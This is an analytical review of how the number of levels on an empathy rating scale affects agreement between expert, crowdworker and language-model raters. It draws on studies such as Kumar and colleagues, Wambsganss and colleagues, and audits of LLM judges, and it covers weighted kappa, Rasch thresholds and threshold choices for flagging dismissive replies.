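The closest thing to a test of short against long scales for rating empathy is a study by Kumar and colleagues, in which experts used scales with three, five and seven levels. The detailed results below come from the 2025 preprint. *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published the study, and the numbers of conversations and ratings in the journal abstract match those in the preprint.

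Three experts each read 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. Fifty conversations came from each of four collections, each with its own rating scheme.

| Scheme | Levels | Questions | Typical conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPITOME | 3 | 3 | 2 turns, 72 words |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 5 | 3 | 5 turns, 75 words |
| Lend an Ear | 5 | 6 | 13 turns, 385 words |
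| Perceived Empathy | 7 | 9 | 2 turns, 226 words |

Each expert gave 1,050 ratings, covering 50 conversations for each of 21 questions. The experts, who also co-wrote the study, were two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. They received a brief overview of each scheme but did not practise together until they agreed, so Kumar and colleagues regard their agreement as a lower bound on what experts can achieve. Three language models gave another 3,150 ratings, and crowdworkers gave 2,844. For EPITOME, the "crowdworkers" were raters hired and trained by Sharma and colleagues, so they were not complete novices.

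### Agreement with three, five and seven levels

The table shows quadratically weighted kappa between pairs of experts. The preprint gives different averages in its text and its results table, so both are included.

| Scheme | Levels | Mean in the text | Mean from the table | Range of medians for single questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPITOME | 3 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.29–0.76 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 5 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.28–0.53 |
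| Lend an Ear | 5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.39–0.70 |
| Perceived Empathy | 7 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.55–0.77 |

The scheme with the most levels had the highest agreement in both the text and the table, so having fewer levels is not enough to make raters agree. EPITOME had the fewest levels, but it came third according to the text and tied with Lend an Ear according to the table.

This result supports long scales less than it seems to, because quadratically weighted kappa tends to rise with the number of levels. In the earlier calculation, two raters whose skill stayed the same reached a kappa of 0.50 with three levels and 0.57 with seven. The kappas for EPITOME and Perceived Empathy differ by 0.06, if the table is right, so scale length could account for the whole difference. If so, the experts perceived empathy about equally consistently under both schemes.

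The schemes also differ in more than their number of levels, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of that number. Perceived Empathy's conversations are three times as long as EPITOME's, which gives raters more to go on. Its questions include how much practical advice the reply contained and how much effort the writer made, which may be easier to judge than understanding. Its nine questions also overlap heavily. Kumar and colleagues measured this with the variance inflation factor, which shows how well the answers to one question can be predicted from the answers to the others. A value of 10 means that the others account for 90 per cent of the variation, and eight of the nine questions exceeded it. Good agreement on "understood", "validated" and "accepted" may therefore reflect agreement on a single underlying judgement.

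Some questions in different schemes ask for nearly the same thing, which allows a fairer comparison. These are the experts' median kappas:

| What the expert judges | Three levels | Longer scale |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.69 (five levels, Lend an Ear) |
| Showing understanding | 0.29 | 0.43 (five levels, Lend an Ear); 0.53 (five levels, Empathetic Dialogues) |
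| Warmth or emotional support | 0.53 | 0.59 (seven levels) |

The three-level scale did better than the five-level scale on one of the three topics and worse on the other two. With only 50 conversations per scheme, none of these differences is reliable. A correlation of 0.60 in a sample that size is compatible with a true value from about 0.39 to 0.75. The topic seems to matter more than the scale. With both three and five levels, experts agreed well about questions and less well about understanding.

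### Why explorations were easy and interpretations were hard

Kumar and colleagues found that raters generally agreed more when judging visible features of the text, such as questions or advice, and less when they had to infer what the supporter intended or how the other person felt. This explains much of the difference in agreement between explorations (0.76), where raters can point to a question mark, and interpretations (0.29), even though both have three levels.

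The median kappa of 0.29 for interpretations is low because the first expert agreed poorly with both of the others (0.26 and 0.29). The second and third experts agreed fairly well with each other (0.62). The first expert may have rated erratically, or may have had a different but consistent idea of what counts as communicating understanding. In the second case, removing levels would not fix the disagreement.

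Language models showed a similar pattern. When Kumar and colleagues gave them three scored examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the experts' median rating with kappas of 0.77 to 0.88 on explorations, but only 0.26 to 0.55 on interpretations. Across all 21 questions, Gemini tended to agree more with the experts where the experts agreed more with each other, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two sets of kappas. The corresponding correlation for crowdworkers was only 0.17.

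Gemini's median agreement with the experts was 0.60, slightly above the experts' 0.58 with one another. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) describes the models as almost as good as experts and much better than non-experts. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because Gemini was compared with the median of three experts, which is steadier than any one of them, and its prompt contained a long guide to empathic communication as well as the scored examples. On whether a reply dismissed the other person's emotions, which can do real harm, Gemini's agreement was only 0.17, against 0.49 for the experts.

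### A weak exploration or a strong one

The reply that experts called a weak exploration and a crowdworker called a strong one included the question "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" This question falls between EPITOME's definitions of the two levels. It is more specific than "What happened?", but it is about the person's friends and family rather than the person's feelings.

The experts sensibly criticised the quality of the question, but the scale's definitions only cover whether it was specific. A rater who applied the definitions literally could defend either score.

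The experts and the crowdworker also disagreed about interpretations in the same reply. The experts rated "Being alone is difficult" as weak because it paraphrased what the person had said. The crowdworker chose "strong" and highlighted "I reconnected with an old friend." Kumar and colleagues object that this phrase does not directly communicate anything about feelings. But EPITOME gives the top level for describing a similar experience or naming the other person's experience, so the crowdworker may have been following the rubric more closely than the experts were.

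Crowdworkers found strong interpretations in 50 per cent of the EPITOME conversations, while experts found them in only 20 per cent. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers lacked nuance or paid too little attention to context. That may be true, but the form the crowdworkers filled in for Sharma and colleagues could also explain the difference. It produced very few "weak" scores for interpretations, so where an expert saw a weak interpretation, the crowdworker's answer usually had to be "none" or "strong".

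Other evidence that crowdworkers rate generously does not depend on that form. They gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48 per cent of the Lend an Ear conversations where the experts' median rating was dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. Each conversation had up to eleven crowdworkers and only three experts, so an odd opinion was more likely to appear among the crowdworkers, but the gap is still large.

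One such reply began, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered it dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody goes through. Four crowdworkers each described it differently, as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration, demonstrating understanding or dismissing emotions. They disagreed about whether the reply was good or bad, not about whether it deserved a 3 or a 4, so they would have given it opposite scores even on a pass-or-fail scale.

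### How often experts missed by one level

Kumar and colleagues also report F1, a statistic that, unlike weighted kappa, gives no credit for near misses. For each level, it combines precision (*P*), the share of a rater's uses of that level that match the reference score, with recall (*R*), the share of items with that reference score that the rater gets right:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

When experts' ratings were compared with the experts' median, their average F1 was 63.9 out of 100 on EPITOME's three levels and 32.0 on Perceived Empathy's seven, even though Perceived Empathy had the better weighted kappa.

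More than half of the 32-point gap comes from chance. Random guessing among equally common levels would score about 33 with three levels and 14 with seven. The rest is probably due to raters choosing neighbouring levels. On practical advice, for example, the experts' median kappa was 0.77, one of the highest in the study, but their F1 was unremarkable. The experts could tell replies with a lot of advice from replies with a little, but could still disagree about whether a particular reply deserved a 5 or a 6.

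Splitting the seven levels into two raised the scores but made them depend heavily on where the scale was split. For one group of scores, on how accepted a reply would make someone feel, Kumar and colleagues found an F1 of 16.4 with all seven levels and an average of 68.4 with two. The two-level F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on the split. For every Perceived Empathy question, at least one split produced a perfect score. So a researcher who reports only a two-level result can make the same raters look mediocre or excellent by changing the split.

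### Three trained raters and five defined levels

*Supporting Cognitive and Emotional Empathic Writing of Students* (Wambsganss, Niklaus and colleagues, 2021) includes a table showing which levels its raters confused, which Kumar and colleagues do not publish for their experts. Three master's students used 14 pages of guidelines to score the parts of 92 German-language reviews, which business students had written of one another's business models, for cognitive and emotional empathy from 1 to 5. The raters had individual training and eight workshops to resolve disagreements, so the study is a good test of how well carefully prepared raters can do.

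Raters still often chose different levels. When one rater gave a cognitive score of 3, another gave a 3 in only 22 per cent of cases and a 4 in 48 per cent. Judging by the two tables of disagreements, raters matched exactly about 27 per cent of the time on each scale, close to the 28 per cent expected by chance for cognitive empathy and 25 per cent for emotional empathy. They were one level apart in a further 59 per cent of cases for cognitive empathy and 54 per cent for emotional empathy.

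Wambsganss and colleagues conclude that raters can score empathy reliably, because most scores fell within "two or three neighboring scores". This is a generous standard, since three neighbouring scores cover more than half of a five-level scale. The paper also reports an agreement coefficient of 0.41 for both scales, of a kind that normally counts only exact matches. But counting only exact matches in the paper's tables gives a coefficient close to zero. Quadratically weighted kappa, which also gives credit for near misses, is 0.38 for cognitive and 0.36 for emotional empathy.

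The raters were still responding to real differences. The tables make it possible to calculate the average score that a second rater gave whenever the first rater chose a particular level:

| First rater's score | Second rater's average, cognitive | Second rater's average, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

If raters could not tell two neighbouring levels apart at all, the second rater's average would be the same for both. The averages are nearly the same for 1 and 2, and the difference between 4 and 5 is small. But they rise clearly between 3 and 4, the boundary that people usually complain about. The rise is 0.4 on the cognitive scale and 0.6 on the emotional one, where it is the largest gap between neighbouring levels.

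The definitions suggest why. At level 3 for emotional empathy, the student writes mostly in the third person. At level 4, the student uses "I" and "you", as in "I am impressed by your idea", so a rater can check the pronouns. Levels 4 and 5 differ in whether emotion appears in various places or throughout the review, which is a matter of degree.

A second pattern suggests that some raters were stricter than others. Random errors should pull the second rater's score towards the average, which was about 3.7 for cognitive empathy. But when the first rater gave a 4, the second most often gave a 5, as we would expect if some raters habitually scored a level higher than others, like the judges in Tinsley and Weiss's example who ranked everyone alike but never gave the same number. Wambsganss and colleagues kept one rater's scores for each review in the full set of 500, and these averaged only 2.94,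 even though the 92 test reviews were a random sample. A student's score probably depended a good deal on which rater they got.

For their automatic classifier, Wambsganss and colleagues merged levels 1 and 2 into "non-empathic" and levels 4 and 5 into "empathic", leaving 3 as "neutral". Applying the same merger to the raters' own disagreements gives these results:

| | Cognitive, five levels | Cognitive, three levels | Emotional, five levels | Emotional, three levels |
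|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 27% | 57% | 27% | 45% |
| Plain kappa | −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Merging levels normally lowers weighted kappa a little, but here kappa hardly fell, which fits the finding that raters barely distinguished 1 from 2 or 4 from 5. This is the strongest evidence in these data for a three-level empathy scale. However, it only supports merging the ends of this particular scale, and doesn't show that raters can't tell 3 from 4. Even with three levels, raters disagreed on about half of the material.

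### A middle score can mean that raters disagreed

Combining several raters' scores creates another difficulty for the middle level. Alazraki, Ghachem and colleagues (2021), in *An Empathetic AI Coach for Self-Attachment Therapy*, needed empathy scores to train a chatbot that guides people through a self-administered therapy. They took 1,100 replies that crowdworkers had written and scored them 0, 1 or 2, where 0 meant not empathetic and 2 strongly empathetic. Two volunteers with healthcare experience then scored them again. Alazraki and colleagues chose three levels to match earlier work on automated empathy recognition, and did not compare them with a longer scale.

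Each reply got the score that at least two of the three raters gave it, or a 1 if all three gave different scores.

| Three raters' scores | Final score |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 |

In the first row, every rater finds the reply mildly empathetic. In the last, one rater finds no empathy, one finds a little and one finds a lot. Both replies have the same number in the dataset, so a model trained on it has to learn a single category that contains both mildly empathetic replies and replies that raters disagree about, which may have little in common. For example, "You'll get through this, you always do" could comfort one reader and irritate another without seeming moderately empathetic to either.

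The rule is reasonable, since 1 is both the average and the median of 0, 1 and 2, but for the same reason other datasets can have this problem. Kumar and colleagues used the median of three experts' ratings as their reference, so a "weak" in their EPITOME benchmark could come from one rating each of none, weak and strong. Using five levels doesn't prevent this, because the median of 1, 3 and 5 is 3. Datasets can avoid the problem by keeping each rater's score or by marking the replies on which all the raters differed.

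A single rater can also give a middle score either because a reply is mildly good or because it does one thing well and another badly. *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots in long emotional conversations, avoids this ambiguity by scoring progress and harm separately. For affective empathy, a reply gets 0, 1 or 2 for progress and 0, −1 or −2 for harm. A progress score of 1 means the reply acknowledges a feeling the user has expressed, and 2 means it recognises one the user has not expressed. A reply that recognises a hidden fear and then blames the user for it gets 2 for progress and −2 for harm, whereas a rater using a single scale might put it in the middle.

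*EMPA* also suggests that a reply may have no single correct level. Its automated judge scores each reply from the point of view of a particular invented user. One such user, a 23-year-old studying for an entrance exam, is irritated by slogans such as "Hard work always pays off", though another student might find the same words encouraging. When Zhang and colleagues changed what the user needed but not the replies, 72.5 per cent of 251 replies scored lower. Some of that drop is to be expected, because they had chosen replies that scored well the first time.

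They also had people rate replies on behalf of invented users, but they treat this only as a supplementary pilot because its results generalise poorly from one user to another. If this is generally true when people judge empathy for somebody else, two raters could disagree about a level just because they imagine different recipients.

### A direct test of whether levels are distinct

Agreement statistics mix up several things: how well raters perceive empathy, how strict they are and whether the levels are distinct. Rasch analysis, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, tries to separate them. It places replies on a continuous line from less to more empathic and estimates where along that line raters move from one level to the next. In a version that allows for several raters, the chance of each level follows from:

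ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = Q − S − Tₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a reply gets level *k*, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability that it gets the level below. Q is how empathic the reply is, S is how strict the rater is, and Tₖ is the threshold between the two levels. For a rater of average strictness (S = 0), a reply exactly at the threshold is equally likely to get either level, and a more empathic reply is more likely to get the higher one.

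On a well-functioning five-level scale, the four thresholds increase in order, for example −2, −0.7, 0.7 and 2. Each level is then the most likely score somewhere on the line, such as 3 for replies between −0.7 and 0.7.

Now suppose the estimates are −2, 0.5, −0.5 and 2. The threshold between 2 and 3 is higher than the threshold between 3 and 4, so the thresholds are disordered. For a reply exactly in the middle of the line, where Q is 0, the formula gives these probabilities:

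| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 35% | 21% | 35% | 5% |

For such a reply, a 2 and a 4 are each more likely than a 3, even though a 3 ought to be the natural choice. A 3 isn't the most likely score at any value of Q, because it is more likely than a 2 only when Q is above 0.5, and more likely than a 4 only when Q is below −0.5. The data should look roughly like this if the strong form of the complaint about 3 and 4 is right.

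An analyst who finds disordered thresholds usually merges the unused level with a neighbour, fits the model again and checks that the remaining thresholds are in order. In this example, 3 could be merged with either 2 or 4, and the statistics don't favour either choice, so the analyst has to read the definitions and decide which level a 3 resembles more. The analyst also has to check how well the new model fits, because Quan and Wang's objection to merging levels under the generalized partial credit model applies to this closely related model too.

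Disordered thresholds mean that a level is not the most likely rating at any point on the line. This may be because raters can't perceive the level or because they rarely needed to use it. EPITOME's "weak" interpretations are so rare that they could easily produce disordered thresholds, and the form is the likely cause. So analysts also check whether the average quality of the replies rises from each level to the next. The second raters' averages in the student reviews are a crude version of that check, without the correction for strictness.

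In an experiment on well-being that used a related model, Kutscher and Eid found the thresholds between levels out of order far more often with eleven levels than with four, but their participants were rating themselves. Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Wambsganss and colleagues report a threshold analysis for observers' ratings of empathy.

Kumar and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could try to separate the raters' strictness from their perception of empathy. The results would be rough, because three experts rating 50 conversations give only 150 scores per question, or about 21 for each of seven levels. The student reviews look more promising. Three people scored every part of 92 reviews on the same five levels, and interpreting those scores requires separating strictness from perception.

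## Whether automated judges can tell neighbouring levels apart

An automated judge can confuse a 3 with a 4 for three reasons. Its scores may be unstable, so that the same reply gets a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. Its scores may cluster on one or two levels, as GPT-4o's did when it gave most speeches to patients the top score for cognitive empathy. Or it may misplace the boundary between levels and consistently give a 3 to replies that people consider a 4. Averaging several runs reduces instability but doesn't help with clustering or misplaced boundaries. A judge can still rank replies well if its boundaries are misplaced, but not if it gives every reply the same score.

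### Repeated runs and different score ranges

Judges are fairly stable when they score the same text twice. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) repeated 82 ratings by GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, and got the same level on 71 of them. OpenAI fixes Luna's temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, so the researchers couldn't lower it to make the ratings more consistent. Perplexity's Decider, which returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, gave identical answers on every repeated item.

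A judge's scores can also change when only the scale changes. Li, Zhao and colleagues had six models and twelve graduate students score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral 7B. The items came equally from six benchmarks covering sentence similarity, toxic language, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and chatbot answers.

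| Scale | Reliability of the students' average (ICC) | Reliability of the models' average (ICC) | Agreement between the two averages (ICC) | Average gap between them, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

People and models agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale, but the differences are small. With 150 items, an ICC of 0.853 is compatible with a true value between about 0.80 and 0.89, although comparisons between scales are somewhat more precise than this range suggests because every scale used the same items and raters. Oddly, agreement on the 0–100 scale was close to that on 0–5, when it should have been the lowest if finer scales confused raters.

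The result is weak evidence about the effect of the number of levels, because raters could use fractions on every scale. A student who thought an answer deserved half marks could write 2.5, 5 or 50, depending on the scale. The experiment therefore tested whether the size of the numbers matters, and did not include a three-point scale.

The poor result for 0–10 may be due to one or two erratic raters. Among the six female students, reliability was almost identical on 0–5 (0.933) and 0–10 (0.932). Among the six male students, it fell from 0.904 to 0.836, and their agreement with the models fell from 0.839 to 0.751. There is no obvious reason why men would struggle with a 0–10 scale, and a group of six is small enough for one or two people to cause such a drop.

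Chance variation between runs could also explain some of the differences. Li, Zhao and colleagues had Llama and Gemini repeat the scoring at four temperatures and concluded that temperature made little difference. But Gemini's agreement with the students on the 0–100 scale was 0.704 at one temperature and 0.784 at the next, a difference of 0.080. In the main results, Gemini's best and worst scales differed by only 0.035 (0.784 and 0.749).

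The best scale also varied by task. The 0–5 scale came first on four of the six benchmarks. The 0–10 scale came last on five but first on chatbot answers, with 0.570 against 0.517 for 0–5. These rankings are uncertain because each benchmark contributed only 25 items. None of the benchmarks measures empathy, though chatbot answers are probably the closest of the six to empathic replies.

The models disagreed about chatbot answers whichever scale they used, which is the larger problem. On the 0–5 scale, the average of the six models' ratings had a reliability of 0.969 for sentence similarity, but only 0.632 for chatbot answers and 0.573 for summaries. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a single model's reliability as about 0.22 for chatbot answers and 0.18 for summaries, compared with 0.43 and 0.53 for a single student.

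*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) also varies the scale and similarly finds that results depend on the task. On its 1–7 scale, 97 per cent of the judge set-ups differed from human ratings of toxicity by more than half a point on average, compared with only 3 per cent for sentiment. No published experiment appears to have varied the number of levels for automated judges of empathy.

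### Scores that move towards the middle

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) looked for central tendency in scores of the Clock Drawing Test. Patients draw a clock face showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Low scores can be a sign of cognitive impairment. The audit tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on 597 drawings, about 100 at each level.

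GPT-5 did best, with 92 per cent of its scores within one level of the human score, compared with 81 to 89 per cent for the other three models. GPT-5's average error was 0.67 levels, which implies that it matched the human score exactly on only slightly more than 40 per cent of the drawings.

GPT-5's errors tended towards the middle of the scale. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that people had scored 5. Some of this is unavoidable, because any error on a drawing that deserves a 0 must be too high. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model trained on thousands of scored clocks. GPT-5 erred towards the middle on 34.0 per cent of the drawings and the trained model on 25.6 per cent, so GPT-5 did have a stronger tendency towards the middle, but only moderately.

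They argue that GPT-5 can perceive the extremes but is reluctant to use the end levels. Their counts support this at the bottom of the scale but not at the top:

| Human score | Drawings to which GPT-5 gave the nearest end level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 34 of 97 got a 0 |
| 1 | 2 of 100 got a 0 |
| 4 | 26 of 100 got a 5 |
| 5 | 22 of 100 got a 5 |

GPT-5 gave a 0 far more often to drawings that deserved it than to those one level better, so it could tell these levels apart but set the boundary too low. At the top of the scale, it gave a 5 slightly more often to drawings people had scored 4 than to those they had scored 5. The audit's other figures imply that it gave a 4 or a 5 to about 80 of the drawings scored 4 and to 82 of those scored 5. It therefore seems not to have distinguished these two levels at all.

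After GPT-5 was shown 30 scored drawings, five per level, its accuracy rose from 22 to 52 per cent on drawings that deserved a 5, but only from 35 to 41 per cent on those that deserved a 0. Removing the medical terms from the instructions cut its accuracy on drawings that deserved a 5 to 5 per cent.

Merging the levels into two would help GPT-5, but not a judge that puts the boundary between them in the wrong place. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues also classed drawings scored 0 to 3 as impaired and those scored 4 or 5 as normal. On this two-level version, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 per cent of the impaired drawings and 81 per cent of the normal ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly classified 99 per cent of the impaired drawings but only 28 per cent of the normal ones, because it gave a score of 3 or less to most drawings that people had scored 4 or 5.

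The rated items are pictures, and the human scores follow a clinical rubric, so the size of the effect may not carry over to text. The same counts would be easy to make for empathy ratings and would show whether a judge that rarely gives a 5 is avoiding that score or can't tell which replies deserve it.

### Boundaries that differ from people's

Rao and Callison-Burch's study, which compared automated judges with human ratings on 5,003 items from seven public benchmarks, shows misplaced boundaries most clearly. The judges were three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and two models that return only probabilities (Decider and Jev). Every judge received the same written criteria, with no examples.

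In one benchmark, two trained raters scored essays by learners of English from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Luna matched the human score on 14 per cent of the ratings, DeepSeek on 15 per cent and Gemini on 30 per cent, while the two raters matched each other on 51 per cent. Most of the models' wrong scores were too low. Adding one level to every score raised Luna's matches to 47 per cent and Gemini's to 60 per cent. The models could evidently tell better essays from worse ones, but they were about a level stricter than the raters.

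These figures depend a good deal on how researchers combine the human scores. The two raters' average fell halfway between two levels for 47 per cent of the ratings, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded these averages up. Rounding them down would raise the share of Gemini's scores that match the human ones from 30 to 58 per cent.

Short scales had the same problem. The table gives the range for Luna, Gemini, DeepSeek and Jev. The last column shows how often one human rater's score matched the rounded average of the other raters' scores.

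| What the judge rated | Levels | Automated judges' exact matches | Human raters' exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion of an essay | 5 | 36–45% | 45% |
| Grammar of an essay | 5 | 0.4–19% | 50% |
| Whether a chatbot discussed topics in depth | 3 | 4% | 58% |
| How interesting a reply was (PersonaChat) | 3 | 17–27% | 61% |
| How interesting a reply was (Topical-Chat) | 3 | 56–63% | 59% |

Random guessing on a three-level scale would match the human raters about a third of the time, so a judge that matches them only 4 per cent of the time must be putting the boundaries between levels in different places. The levels for depth were "No", "Somewhat" and "Yes", and the judges applied a stricter standard for "Yes" than the human raters did. The comparison covered only about 25 conversations, but all four judges had the same result.

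The last two rows use the same level definitions for two collections of conversations. Human raters gave the top level in 59 per cent of their ratings on PersonaChat and in 35 per cent on Topical-Chat. They may have been judging each reply against the others in its collection, which an automated judge scoring one reply at a time can't do. Adding a level to every automated score raised the share that matched the human ratings to between 70 and 80 per cent on PersonaChat but lowered it on Topical-Chat. A correction that works for empathy ratings on a support forum could therefore make ratings of doctors' letters worse.

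The rubric words its levels for cohesion and grammar differently. The definition of a 4 for cohesion includes "reference and transitional words", which a reader can find in the essay. The grammar levels differ only in quantity, from "many errors" to "some errors" to "minimal errors", and the rubric doesn't specify how many errors count as "some". Unlike the automated judges, the human raters had learned from training what to expect of pupils at this stage. The rubric's description of level 5 as "native-like" may also have made the automated judges stricter.

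Results from a benchmark of chatbot answers fit this explanation. The automated judges agreed best with the human ratings on how much detail an answer contained, with weighted kappas of 0.58 to 0.69. On the other three qualities they rated, including correctness, kappa was at most 0.33.

Other research partly supports the idea that agreement is higher for traits that are easier to see. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), automated judges and people rated the same 300 texts for five traits. Their ICC was 0.45 for verbosity, which is easy to see, and only 0.12 for deference. But it was highest, at 0.51, for guardedness, which is hardly easier to see than deference.

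Rao and Callison-Burch call their explanation exploratory because they based it on inspecting the judges' errors and did not test reworded definitions. Decider is also a partial exception to it. It matched the human grammar scores 41 per cent of the time with the same vague definitions, and it did best on syntax rather than cohesion. Its makers have disclosed nothing that explains these results.

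Using more judges or stronger ones did not solve the problem. On the essays, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between two automated judges but only 0.18 between a judge and the human scores. The judges shared a standard that differed from the raters', so agreement among them is poor evidence that they are right. Even with more reasoning effort, the language models scored below the human raters on most benchmarks, as did the more expensive GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

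### Large and small differences in empathy

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) tested automated judges on empathy. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an empathic reply and a colder one with similar length and advice, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a short neutral one. Three to five people rated each reply from 1 to 5, and nobody saw two replies to the same question. The researchers then checked whether each judge ranked the replies in the same order as the median human ratings.

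In one example, someone has packed all the cutlery before a move and has no fork for a takeaway. The empathic reply acknowledges the frustration and adds, "Don't be too hard on yourself." The colder reply begins, "These things happen to everyone." Both suggest chopsticks or asking a neighbour. The neutral reply only lists alternatives to a fork.

| Judge | Empathic against colder reply | Empathic against short neutral reply |
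|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 99.7% |
| Classifier trained on empathy ratings, five levels | 61% | 91% |
| Model trained on empathy ratings, continuous score | 58% | 97% |

The general-purpose judges were almost perfect when two replies differed greatly, but did poorly when the difference was small. On these close pairs, GPT-4o agreed with people only 50 per cent of the time for everyday questions, and 71 per cent of the time for questions with a factual answer.

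The last column may overstate how well the judges did, because the neutral replies were much shorter and a judge could have scored very well just by choosing the longer reply. The figures for close pairs may be too low, because Shi and colleagues counted near-ties as disagreements. A judge that gave two similar replies a 4 was counted as disagreeing, even though it hadn't put them in the wrong order. Ties probably don't fully explain the low figures, since the model with a continuous score, which should rarely produce exact ties, did no better.

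It is also unclear how well a person would have done. "These things happen to everyone" may sound dismissive to one reader and reassuring to another, and a median of three to five ratings is not very stable. If another person agreed with the medians on 65 per cent of the close pairs, 60 per cent would be a respectable result for an automated judge. Shi and colleagues could check this by holding out one rater at a time, as He and colleagues did with ratings of code.

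The percentages in the table imply about 300 close pairs, so the classifier trained on empathy ratings led Gemini by about three. This hardly supports Shi and colleagues' suggestion that such a classifier can learn finer boundaries than a general-purpose judge.

### Three levels in psychotherapy transcripts

Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) report much better agreement in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*. They had GPT-4o-mini rate therapists' remarks on EPITOME's three-level scales. The model also labelled each remark as a reflection or not, where a reflection restates or builds on what the client has said. It scored every remark three times, and the researchers averaged the results. Three trained students rated 50 remarks for each quality.

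| | Levels | Reliability of the students' average (ICC) | GPT-4o-mini and the students (ICC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 3 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Interpretations | 3 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Explorations | 3 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Reflection | 2 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The model agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another, except on explorations. However, these ICCs are for averaged ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single student's reliability was only about 0.37 for emotional reactions and 0.61 for explorations.

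The results are compatible with Shi and colleagues' findings. Chen, Swartz and colleagues chose remarks to represent the different levels, so their sample ranged from no empathy to strong empathy, and that wide range raises the ICC. Shi and colleagues' close pairs were designed to differ only slightly. Judges using EPITOME also look for things they can find in the text, such as a named feeling or a specific question, whereas Shi and colleagues asked for an overall rating of empathy.

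Five newer models all did better than GPT-4o-mini with the same prompts. The average ICC for the three EPITOME scales was 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.77 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.80 for GPT-5.5, 0.82 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fifty remarks per scale are too few to rank the newer models reliably. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are also older models, so their results may understate how well current judges can tell close pairs apart.

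Even an ICC of 0.84 doesn't show that a judge can recognise the middle level. Suppose people give a third of the remarks a 0, a third a 1 and a third a 2. A judge scores all the 0s and 2s correctly but gives each of the 1s either a 0 or a 2 at random. The average squared distance between its scores and the people's is 0.33, compared with 1.67 expected by chance, so quadratically weighted kappa is 1 − 0.33 / 1.67, or 0.80. The equivalent ICC for the average of the judge and the people would be 0.89, which is higher than any of the six models scored, even though the judge never rates a remark as "weak" (1).

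## How many levels different uses of an empathy rating need

The number of levels a scale needs depends on how the scores will be used. A judge that never gives the middle score may still be good enough for comparing two chatbots' averages, but it can't identify replies that are only mildly empathic.

### Flagging replies that lack empathy

A support service may want to catch cold or dismissive replies so that a supervisor can step in. Raters then only need to separate acceptable replies from unacceptable ones, so it doesn't matter if they confuse a 4 with a 5. Missing a bad reply is usually worse than flagging a good one, because a person in distress receives the bad reply, while a false alarm only takes up some of a supervisor's time.

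A rating used for a yes-or-no decision may still need more than two levels. Erik (2026), in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, argues against reducing numerical outcomes to two categories. A commenter on the post gives the example of a track coach, who either picks a runner or doesn't, but still uses a stopwatch that shows more than "fast" and "slow".

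Suppose raters score 1,000 replies from 1 to 5, and 50 of the replies really do lack empathy. The service can then choose where to draw the line (the numbers are invented):

| Scores flagged | Bad replies caught | Good replies flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 61% |
| 1 and 2 | 42 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 31% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 48 of 50 | 380 of 950 | 11% |

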